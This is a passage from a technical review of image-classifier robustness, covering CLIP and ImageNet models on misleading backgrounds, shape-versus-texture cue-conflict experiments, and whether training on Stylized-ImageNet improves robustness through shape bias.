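Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. But they deliberately chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, because earlier tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. This puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage. The best CLIP model in the table and ConvNeXt-L are equally accurate on the easy photographs, and their accuracy drops differ by less than two points. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on another set of misleading cues. CLIP was more robust than ordinary linear classifiers on that set, though worse with ambiguous class names such as "crane" and with writing in the picture. The ranking evidently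 depends on how researchers choose the cues.

CounterAnimal is more informative about differences among CLIP models. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion images only reduced ViT-B/16's drop in accuracy from 20.9 to 20.0 points. A much larger model trained on the same 2 billion images had a drop of 10.6 points, and more carefully filtered data also reduced the drop. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with captions on pictures in which most examples of a class had the same background colour. It was no more robust than a network trained on labels, even when the captions named the colour.

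It is less certain that backgrounds cause the drop. Animals in different places also differ in pose, distance and visibility. For example, a vulture usually has its wings spread in the sky but not in a tree. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, the drop for CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found an even smaller role for the background in *Concept Regions Matter*. They hid groups of similar patches from CLIP ViT-B/16 and counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay outside the animal. These were 6.2% of errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. The model got 32.1% of easy and 46.6% of hard photographs wrong, so background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. Most errors were confusions between similar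 animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method probably misses some of the background's effect. For example, grass may change the answer from jaguar to cheetah even though most of the evidence for "cheetah" comes from the animal. Rubinstein and colleagues may have overestimated the effect, because they also enlarged the animals when they removed the backgrounds. The two studies suggest that backgrounds cause between a tenth and a little under half of the drop.

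### Generated and edited scenes

Image generators can put any object in any scene without visible seams. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, to combine 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, with prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 94 to 96% of these pictures correctly, so odd combinations alone caused few errors.

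To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four models all got wrong, and paid people to check that the object was recognisable. This left 4,835 images, more than three quarters of them with altered backgrounds. On those, ResNet-101 scored 12.4% and ViT-B/16, a CLIP model not used in the selection, scored 20.6%.

The selection of images explains much of these low scores. When Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1%, lower than its 21.9% on all of ImageNet-D. ImageNet-D, like the search for the worst background in ImageNet-9, is good evidence that different models share some failures, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

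Training methods that help with blurred or noisy pictures did not help on ImageNet-D. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 10.2%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet lowered this to 8.8%, and three other ways of distorting the training images gave 8.8 to 10.1%. Fine-tuning on generated pictures raised a ResNet-18 from 8.6 to 27.9%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with Stable Diffusion's style. But accuracy also rose on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds. It went from 21.5 to 26.1%, slightly more than extra training on ImageNet achieved.

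Zhang and colleagues also tested chat models that accept images. LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3% on the altered backgrounds and MiniGPT-4 scored 71.8%, but each question offered only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers. It scored 40.1% on easy photographs and 30.1% on hard ones, a quarter less. Both chat models date from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to the chat models of 2026.

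Agarwal and colleagues generated a test set without selecting for failures. They used an image-editing model to move objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 scenes, producing 33,000 pictures. The 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports a human rating of 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the editing preserved the objects. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on the originals, though the drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of the model's mistakes, and 33.9% when the researchers also shrank the object. The most accurate of the 18 models they compared classified 65.2% of the pictures with new scenes correctly, and 15.9% of its errors were background-driven.

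### Backgrounds at increasing distance from the object

Most of these tests compare backgrounds that fit the object with backgrounds that don't. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the effect of backgrounds between these extremes. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-completion model and checked the results by eye. They then pasted in objects from 918 classes.

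To order the classes by similarity, Bersch and colleagues compared the lists of weights that trained classifiers store for each class in their last layer. Classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is zero when the lists point in the same direction. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten ImageNet classifiers. They could then take a scene that originally showed a jacamar, a tropical bird, and insert objects from classes ranging from most to least like a jacamar.

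Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, which included CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP. The drop from the nearest to the farthest classes was about 9 to 19 points. Every picture contains a pasted object, so pasting alone cannot explain the trend. The trend also persisted when Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's position and size, for the particular object and background, and, in a separate sample, for visible edges. They could not fully rule out that distant pairs also match less well in appearance, such as lighting.

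The distance measures visual similarity as classifiers learn it, rather than similarity in meaning. Distances taken from WordNet or from text produced different curves. The decline in accuracy with distance was also an average over backgrounds. Natural scenes accounted for most of it, while accuracy rose with distance in some scenes, more often ones with human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

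### When using the background is reasonable

The remaining objection is that a good classifier should use the background. Bersch and colleagues found that models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects on plain backgrounds than on the original photographs, so natural surroundings seem to help. Moayeri and colleagues also point to earlier work in which removing misleading cues reduced accuracy and harmed some groups more than others.

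Probability theory gives a rough standard for how much weight the background deserves. Suppose that a classifier must decide between a cow and a seal, which are equally common, and that the object and the background provide independent evidence once the animal is known:

odds of cow to seal = (how many times likelier the visible animal is for a cow) × (how many times likelier the background is for a cow)

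Suppose that beaches are 20 times as common in photographs of seals as in photographs of cows. If an animal on a beach is blurred and its shape is three times as likely for a cow as for a seal, the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of "seal", so that is the better answer. If the animal is clear and its appearance is 1,000 times as likely for a cow, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of "cow", despite the beach.

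If a researcher assigns backgrounds at random, the beach no longer makes a seal more likely, and answering "seal" for the blurred shape becomes a mistake. A classifier that weighs the evidence correctly for ordinary photographs can therefore lose accuracy on random backgrounds. An error on an object that the classifier has plainly detected is a clearer sign of a fault.

Bersch and colleagues found such errors in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by checking which class each patch supported. In some pictures, many patches supported the right class but the network's final answer was wrong. The right class was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the second choice, based partly on how compactly its patches clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors and spoiled 456 correct answers. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the 75,000 pictures used to tune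 it. However, most of the accuracy lost with distance came from pictures in which few patches supported the right class, so overlooked evidence explains only part of the decline.

Some uses of context are harmful even when the context reliably predicts the label. Aniraj and colleagues mention classifiers that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays partly from the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier may do well on average but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

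The first stage of Aniraj and colleagues' model uses the whole picture to select the patches that show the object, and the second classifies the picture from those patches alone. On ImageNet-9 this model had a background gap of 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the DINOv2 model of the same size. It scored 4.0 points higher than DINOv2 on Mixed-Rand and only 0.6 points lower on the original photographs.

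## Cue-conflict images: a cat's shape with an elephant's skin

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and four CNNs trained on ImageNet with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. People nearly always classified the images by shape, while the networks more often classified them by texture. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 classified as an Indian elephant. The experiment started the dispute over whether CNNs are biased towards texture.

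### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

Many researchers at the time explained CNNs with what Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis, in which early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers recognise a car from its parts. The texture hypothesis is that textures matter more to a CNN than an object's global shape.

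"Shape" means all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. "Texture" means a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a single bottle is not a texture but a picture full of bottles is, even though each bottle still has a shape, so the two terms overlap at small scales. The texture hypothesis contrasts texture with the shape of the whole object, not with every contour.

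Some of the best evidence for the shape hypothesis came from drawings. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks had been trained on photographs, but they correctly named 80 to 90% of the drawings in colour, roughly 70% without colour and 40% as black silhouettes. People also did worst on the silhouettes.

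In another test, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes, each of them tall, square or wide, and either spiky, smooth or cube-like. People judged two spiky shapes to be similar even when their proportions differed, and the CNNs' outputs grouped the shapes in much the same way. But spikes and smooth edges are properties of short stretches of contour, so a network could group these shapes without representing any of them as a whole.

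The evidence for the texture hypothesis was more scattered. BagNets had reached high accuracy from small patches, and VGG-16 still recognised most images after an algorithm scrambled their layout. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a classifier that used only the texture statistics inside a CNN and was almost as accurate as the CNN. But none of these results shows which cue an ordinary network uses when both shape and texture are available.

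### Textures pasted onto silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, put the two cues in conflict by filling each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball or a camel with a zebra's stripes. The top answer from VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. It classified an airplane with otter fur as a hatchet, with "nail" and "hook" among its next choices.

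Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities the network gave the two classes. The texture's class got the higher probability in 23 images and the shape's class in 17. The shape's class was ahead for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. One explanation they considered is that many tools and instruments have a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their overall proportions. A network that detects only short stretches of contour would then do better on the man-made objects.

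To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and altered each in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other they kept the global shape and gave the outline jagged edges.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct class in its top five | People, after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
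| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Baker and colleagues concluded that CNNs use local shape but have no access to global shape. The contrast with people is striking, but six images and one network are a small basis for such a general claim. The jagged edges also added a misleading cue, since the network often labelled the images as curly-haired dogs such as poodles. The experiment is better evidence that VGG-19 can classify images without global shape than that it cannot represent global shape.

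### Why silhouettes and line drawings did not settle the question

A simpler way to compare the hypotheses is to remove the texture and see whether a network still recognises the object. Geirhos and colleagues did this with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. People and CNNs recognised nearly all of the originals and did equally well on greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings that an edge-detection program made from the photographs.

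*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) lists scores on these pictures for each person and for a range of CNNs. The ten people who saw the silhouettes averaged 75%, and ResNet-50 scored 54%. On the line drawings, another ten people averaged 87%, and ResNet-50 scored 14%. Guessing among the 16 possible answers would score about 6%.

The low scores fit the texture hypothesis, but a network trained on photographs has seen almost no line drawings and may fail on them because they are unfamiliar, whichever cue it relies on. Baker and colleagues found signs of this when they tested VGG-19 on 40 outline drawings. The network ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of them, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white.

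In their silhouette tests, VGG-19's top five answers included the right class for 20 of 40 black silhouettes on white, but for only 9 when the silhouettes were red and 7 when they were white on black. The shapes were identical in all three sets, so the differences must come from the colouring. A low score on one such set is therefore a poor measure of how well a network recognises shape.

Geirhos and colleagues wanted pictures that were closer to photographs and contained a full set of textures. When a picture has both a recognisable shape and a recognisable texture, a preference for one is harder to explain by the absence of the other. They therefore treated the cue-conflict test as the decisive one.

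### Making the conflict images

The 160 photographs supplied the shapes, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. The categories are five animals, such as bears and elephants, five vehicles, such as bicycles and trucks, and six other objects, such as clocks, knives and ovens. Another 48 photographs, three per category, supplied the textures. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Few man-made objects have a surface that identifies them, so Geirhos and colleagues used pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.

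Geirhos and colleagues replaced any source picture that any of the four networks misclassified. Without this check, a network might ignore an elephant's skin only because it could not recognise elephant skin.

Each cue-conflict image combines an object photograph with a texture photograph through iterative style transfer. This algorithm changes the pixels of a new picture step by step until it approximately meets two conditions, both measured with a CNN. The CNN's deeper layers must respond to the new picture much as they do to the object photograph, which preserves the object photograph's layout. The statistics of the filter responses, pooled over the whole picture, must match those of the texture photograph. Pooling discards position, so the second condition transfers the texture without the texture photograph's layout.

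The source pictures can be combined in 160 × 48 = 7,680 ways, too many for one person to view in a session. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, so the researchers calculated shape bias from only the 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict.

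ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% on the original photograph and "Indian elephant" 81.4% on the elephant-skin texture alone. On the combined picture, a cat with elephant skin, its top class was "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, followed by the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan.

### Testing people on the same images

Each participant sat in a dark cabin with their head on a chin rest. In each trial, they looked at a small square for 300 ms and then saw the image. The main text of the 2018 paper gives the image's display time as 300 ms, but the appendix gives 200 ms. The shorter time fits the appendix's total of 2,200 ms per trial, and Geirhos and colleagues also give 200 ms in *Beyond accuracy*.

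A patch of visual noise then covered the image for 200 ms to limit feedback from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. This made the comparison fairer, because the four CNNs pass information in one direction only. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The networks chose among the same 16 categories, with their 1,000 ImageNet classes grouped so that "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

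Participants were told to click on the object they saw and that "There is no right or wrong answer". The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Beforehand, participants practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake.

The study had 97 participants and 48,560 trials across nine experiments. Only ten people did the cue-conflict test with neutral instructions, each viewing all 1,280 images in about 47 minutes. Those trials are enough to establish a large difference between people and networks on these images, though the participants were all between 20 and 29 years old.

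### Calculating shape bias

Written as a formula, the measure is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer, while any other answer drops out of the formula. Three invented networks, each tested on 1,200 images, show the effect:

| Invented network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
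|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 720 | 240 | 25% |
| B | 30 | 90 | 1,080 | 25% |
| C | 240 | 240 | 720 | 50% |

Network B recognises almost nothing, yet it has the same shape bias as A. Network C predicts the shape's class exactly as often as A does, but its shape bias is twice as high because it predicts the texture's class less often. A higher shape bias can therefore mean better recognition of shapes, worse recognition of textures, or both.

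In a real example, the textured silhouettes of Baker and colleagues, VGG-19 gave five shape answers and four texture answers, so its shape bias would be 56%. That figure would be based on only nine of the 40 images, and one different answer could bring it below 50%.

### What people and networks answered

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
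| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks preferred texture, though AlexNet only moderately. Geirhos and colleagues found the same preference in three further CNNs, including ResNet-152, a much deeper version of ResNet-50. They reversed the preference in ResNet-50 by training it on Stylized-ImageNet.

By the counts in *Beyond accuracy*, the ten participants named the shape's category on 78% of the images on average, with a range of 62 to 86%. The figure of 95.9% therefore does not mean that people recognised nearly every shape. Texture answers were rare, so roughly a fifth of the trials must have ended with some other answer or none. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

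ResNet-50 named the shape's category on 18% of the images and AlexNet on 19%. These percentages come from a later run with a different copy of AlexNet, and they include the 80 images without a conflict. If the two copies of AlexNet behave alike, AlexNet's shape bias is almost twice ResNet-50's because AlexNet gave fewer texture answers, not because it recognised many more shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues checked in 2020 whether CNNs name the shape on the same images as people do. Some agreement arises by chance. If a person names the shape on 78% of images and a network on 18%, independently, both will succeed on 14% and both will fail on 18%, so they will agree on 32%. On the cue-conflict images, agreement between people and CNNs was close to the level expected by chance. The CNNs agreed with one another much more than with people, and even more than people agreed with one another. So the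 few shapes that networks name are not mainly the ones that people find easy.

Two control experiments tested whether people had merely guessed what the researchers wanted. Ten new participants were told to ignore the texture and name the shape, and they gave almost the same answers as people given neutral instructions. Another ten were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. People apparently find it hard to disregard shape even when they try, at least when they see images so briefly.

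A third control replaced style transfer with a simpler method, much like that of Baker and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture photographs and showed them to 32 more people, who again preferred shape. The CNNs' preference for texture was weaker than before. The researchers consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated. Still, the strength of a network's preference evidently depends on how the two cues are combined, a problem that later critics of the test took up.

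### Children and macaques

The human preference for shape appears early. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* reports a test of cue-conflict images on adults and children from the age of four. Shape bias was about 88 to 97% in every age group. Young children recognised fewer kinds of object than adults, but when their answers matched one of the two cues, it was nearly always shape.

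Macaques gave less consistent answers. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, used photographs from ten categories to train two monkeys to choose between two objects, then tested them on images from the 2018 experiment. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right 80 to 89% of the time, depending on the shape. When the two conflicted, accuracy varied widely with the pairing, falling to 14% for elephant shapes with chair textures.

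If the monkeys had simply failed to recognise the elephant, guessing between the two options would have given them about 50%. They scored 14%, so the texture probably pushed them towards the wrong option. But this result comes from one pairing and two animals, so it is not comparable to the human shape bias of 95.9%. Zaidi and Kar conclude only that macaques' use of shape depends on the context and is less robust than humans'.

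*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, using a different set of images. The neurons responded to both shape and texture. When the researchers used these responses to decide which of two images matched a third, the matches followed texture rather than shape, about as strongly as they did for deep networks. People's preference for shape may therefore depend on later processing. If so, a CNN with a texture bias could still be a reasonable model of this region, though a poor model of people's final answers.

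### Preference is not reliance

The experiment shows that these CNNs usually preferred texture to shape in images made by style transfer, while people preferred shape. Geirhos and colleagues went further and concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". That is a claim about reliance, but the experiment didn't measure how much accuracy a network loses on ordinary photographs when their texture is removed.

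In the earlier example of ambulances and fire engines, the classifier relied on the lettering whenever it conflicted with other cues, but could still identify the vehicles without it. Similarly, a network could label every cat shape with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise ordinary cats by their shape when their fur is blurred.

Baker and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call the latency problem. A network may have learned to use shape, but this may not show because other cues influence its answer more. Burgert and colleagues later challenged the 2018 conclusion by suppressing texture, shape and colour separately and comparing the losses in accuracy.

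## Stylized-ImageNet: training on images whose texture says nothing about the class

ResNet-50 normally relies more on texture than on shape to classify images, but training it on Stylized-ImageNet reverses this. Geirhos and colleagues made the dataset for a 2018 study by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They found that networks trained on it were also more robust to many distortions, and attributed this to their greater reliance on shape. Later experiments confirm that training on stylized images can make networks more robust, but provide little evidence that reliance on shape is the reason.

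Stylized-ImageNet gives each photograph in ImageNet's training and validation sets the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeps the photograph's label. The paintings come from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on the data-science website Kaggle. Each painting is used for about 17 photographs on average, usually of different classes. One photograph of a lemur may look like a watercolour and another like a dark oil portrait. Choosing the paintings at random breaks the link between texture and label, much as Mixed-Rand does for backgrounds.

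### How AdaIN repaints a photograph

The repainting method is adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. It uses the early layers of VGG-19, a CNN already trained to recognise objects, to turn the photograph and the painting into feature channels. A channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responds at each position.

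AdaIN then adjusts each of the photograph's channels separately. It subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how far the values typically lie from the mean. It multiplies the result by the standard deviation of the painting's channel and adds the painting's mean:

AdaIN(*x*, *y*) = σ(*y*) × (*x* − μ(*x*)) / σ(*x*) + μ(*y*)

Here *x* is a channel of the photograph, *y* is the same channel of the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions.

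Suppose a channel has only four positions, and its values for the photograph are 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so normalising gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the painting's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the new values are 9, 9, 11 and 11. The channel now has the painting's statistics, but its high values are still where the photograph had them. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high mean in this channel, and AdaIN gives the photograph's channel that high mean while preserving the photograph's layout.

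Finally, a second network, the decoder, converts the adjusted channels back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. They penalised it when VGG-19's responses to the finished picture differed from the adjusted channels, or when the means and standard deviations of those responses differed from the painting's.

Geirhos and colleagues had made the cue-conflict images with a slower, iterative style transfer method. They chose AdaIN for Stylized-ImageNet partly because it is nearly a thousand times faster. The iterative method can take minutes per picture, and even at one minute each, ImageNet's 1.33 million training and validation photographs would take one processor two and a half years. The team also wanted the training and test images to come from different methods, so that a network could not score well on the test merely by learning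 the peculiarities of one method.

This precaution helps only partly, because both methods replace statistics of a CNN's filter responses. A network could learn to discount these statistics wherever they look artificially imposed, which would raise its score on the cue-conflict test even if it became no better at recognising whole shapes.

### Small patches no longer suffice

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and three BagNets, which classify images using only small patches, on stylized images and compared them with versions trained on photographs. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent, with the training images before each arrow and the test images after it.

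| Network | Photographs → photographs | Photographs → stylized | Stylized → stylized | Stylized → photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 16.4% on stylized images, while the one trained on stylized images scored 82.6% on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that what a network learns from stylized images carries over well to photographs, but not the other way around.

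The comparison is not quite even. According to the paper's appendix, every network trained on stylized images started from weights already trained on ImageNet photographs, because this gave better results. The ordinary network was trained only on photographs. Still, the retrained networks did not simply keep their earlier accuracy on photographs. For the BagNet with 9-pixel patches, it fell from 70.0% to 10.9% after training on stylized images.

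The BagNet results are the best evidence that stylization removes local cues. A BagNet that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels can classify 70% of photographs correctly, but only 10% of stylized images, even when trained on stylized images. To do well on Stylized-ImageNet, a network has to combine information from larger parts of the picture. ResNet-50 beat the BagNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels by about six points on photographs and by 30 points on stylized images.

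Some local information survived the style transfer. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches still reached 48.9%, compared with 0.5% for guessing, probably because patches of that size show recognisable contours of parts such as eyes or wheels. Style transfer also changes colours and redraws fine contours. A network limited to 9-pixel patches would lose these cues too, so its drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of texture alone.

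### Four ways of training ResNet-50

Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, compared with 96% for people. AlexNet and VGG-16 also became more shape-biased. A standard CNN can therefore learn to rely more on shape than on texture if texture doesn't predict the class in its training images.

A network with such a preference isn't necessarily good at recognising whole shapes. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested networks on pictures in which the elements of a natural scene form the outline of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of them. One trained on stylized images identified it in 14.3% and still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. A ResNet-50 trained with their method, which imitates the development of a child's eyesight,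 reached 36.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on stylized images and photographs together. They then trained a copy of this network further on photographs alone and called the result Shape-ResNet. To see whether the training helped with other tasks, they used each network as the basis of an object detector, which has to draw a box around every object in a picture, and tested the detectors on the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset.

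They tested corruption with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. Its usual score divides a network's error by AlexNet's, so a score of 100 is as bad as AlexNet and lower scores are better. Geirhos and colleagues did not give the shape bias of the two jointly trained networks in their comparison, but Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured it in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

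| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Object detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21% | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 81% | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | about 33% | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs (Shape-ResNet) | about 20% | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Shape-ResNet was the most accurate on ImageNet and the best at detection. Geirhos and colleagues thought a shape-based network has an advantage in detection because the boxes follow the outlines of whole objects. But Shape-ResNet has about the same shape bias as the ordinary network, apparently because the final training on photographs restored the preference for texture. The network trained only on stylized images had by far the highest shape bias, but it was no better at detection than the ordinary one.

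Longer training may explain part of Shape-ResNet's advantage. The model started from ordinary ImageNet weights, then trained for 45 epochs on both datasets and another 60 on the photographs alone. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary ResNet-50 given the same amount of extra training on photographs.

### Robust to noise, but not to blur

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on images with gradually stronger distortions, including noise, reduced contrast and filters that remove either coarse or fine detail. The network trained only on stylized images was less accurate than the ordinary one on undistorted images, but more accurate on nearly all the distorted ones. Its accuracy on the distorted images was close to that of humans, though it had not been trained on any of these distortions.

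Blur was the exception, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because paintings add a lot of fine detail to the training images and the network came to depend on sharp edges. A later measurement by Gavrikov and Keuper fits this explanation. When they removed fine detail from ImageNet pictures with filters of several strengths, the stylized-trained network kept on average 56% of its normal accuracy, and the ordinary one kept 63%.

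On ImageNet-C, the network trained only on stylized images did slightly worse overall than the ordinary network, with an error of 77.3 against 76.7. Its error was lower for all three kinds of noise, but higher for three of the four kinds of blur, for changes in brightness and for JPEG compression. Training on both stylized and ordinary images reduced the overall error to 69.3, with improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions.

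These scores depend on accuracy as well as robustness, since a network that misclassifies many clean images will also misclassify many corrupted ones. In Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, the stylized-trained network classified 39.8% of corrupted images correctly, which was 66% of its score on clean ones. The ordinary network classified 41.1% correctly, which was 54% of its clean score. The stylized-trained network therefore lost a smaller share of its accuracy, but the ordinary network was still slightly more accurate on corrupted images.

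### Shape bias without robustness

The 2018 paper's title ends with "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb textures but leave an object's shape fairly stable, so a network that uses shape should classify images with these disturbances more accurately.

Stylized images could also help simply as data augmentation, since training on altered copies of images often makes networks less sensitive to alterations in general. Style transfer may be a strong augmentation that happens to raise shape bias too. In that case, it would cause both the lower sensitivity and the shape bias, without either causing the other.

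Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* To teach a network about shape without style transfer, they used an edge detector to turn photographs into black-and-white outlines. They also stylized these outlines and, in another version, overlaid the stylized outlines on the original photographs at half strength.

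They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on each version of 20 ImageNet classes. They also trained every network on ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures, so differences in clean accuracy could not explain the results. The table shows the networks' answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on 15 corruptions. The shape bias is calculated from the two counts.

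| Training images besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Outlines | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized outlines | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Outlines, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs overlaid with stylized outlines | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

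Training on outlines raised shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by almost three points. Training on the overlaid photographs gave the best accuracy on corrupted images, with a much lower shape bias than training on the stylized photographs. All four networks trained with some form of style transfer scored above 71% on corrupted images, while the two trained without it scored below 65%.

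Mummadi and colleagues describe the outline network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs because they count only shape answers. The usual ratio reverses the order, since the outline network also gave more texture answers. Their conclusion holds with either measure. They also cut pictures into 16 pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but leaves most of the texture. In one comparison, a network trained on photographs still recognised 67% of the shuffled pictures, compared with 38% for one trained with stylized photographs and 34% for one trained with outlines. The outline network thus depended on the arrangement of the whole picture at least as much as the stylized-trained one, but it was far less robust.

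The result also held for a larger network, ResNet-50, whose accuracy on corrupted images was 58.0% after training on photographs, 52.2% with outlines and 78.2% with stylized photographs. Two other CNN designs showed a similar pattern. Taking the styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well, so unusual styles were not essential.

However, outlines are a narrow way to teach shape. Noise adds false edges to a picture and blur removes real ones, so a network that relies on crisp outlines might fail where one that better captures an object's overall form would not. The experiment shows that increasing shape bias does not always improve robustness, but some other use of shape might still help.

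Mummadi and colleagues also froze all the filters of an ordinary network and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift each channel. Retraining on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%, though this does not measure robustness, since the network was trained on the same corruption it was tested on. Retraining on stylized images instead raised the number of cue-conflict images it classified by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. The original network evidently already had useful filters for shape and for blurred pictures, but gave them little weight.

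### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

If shape bias caused robustness, networks with a higher shape bias should be more robust however they acquired it. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 design and no training images from outside ImageNet. The networks differed in how they were trained, for example in their use of augmentations, adversarial training or newer training recipes. Earlier comparisons had often mixed different designs, which may affect both shape bias and robustness.

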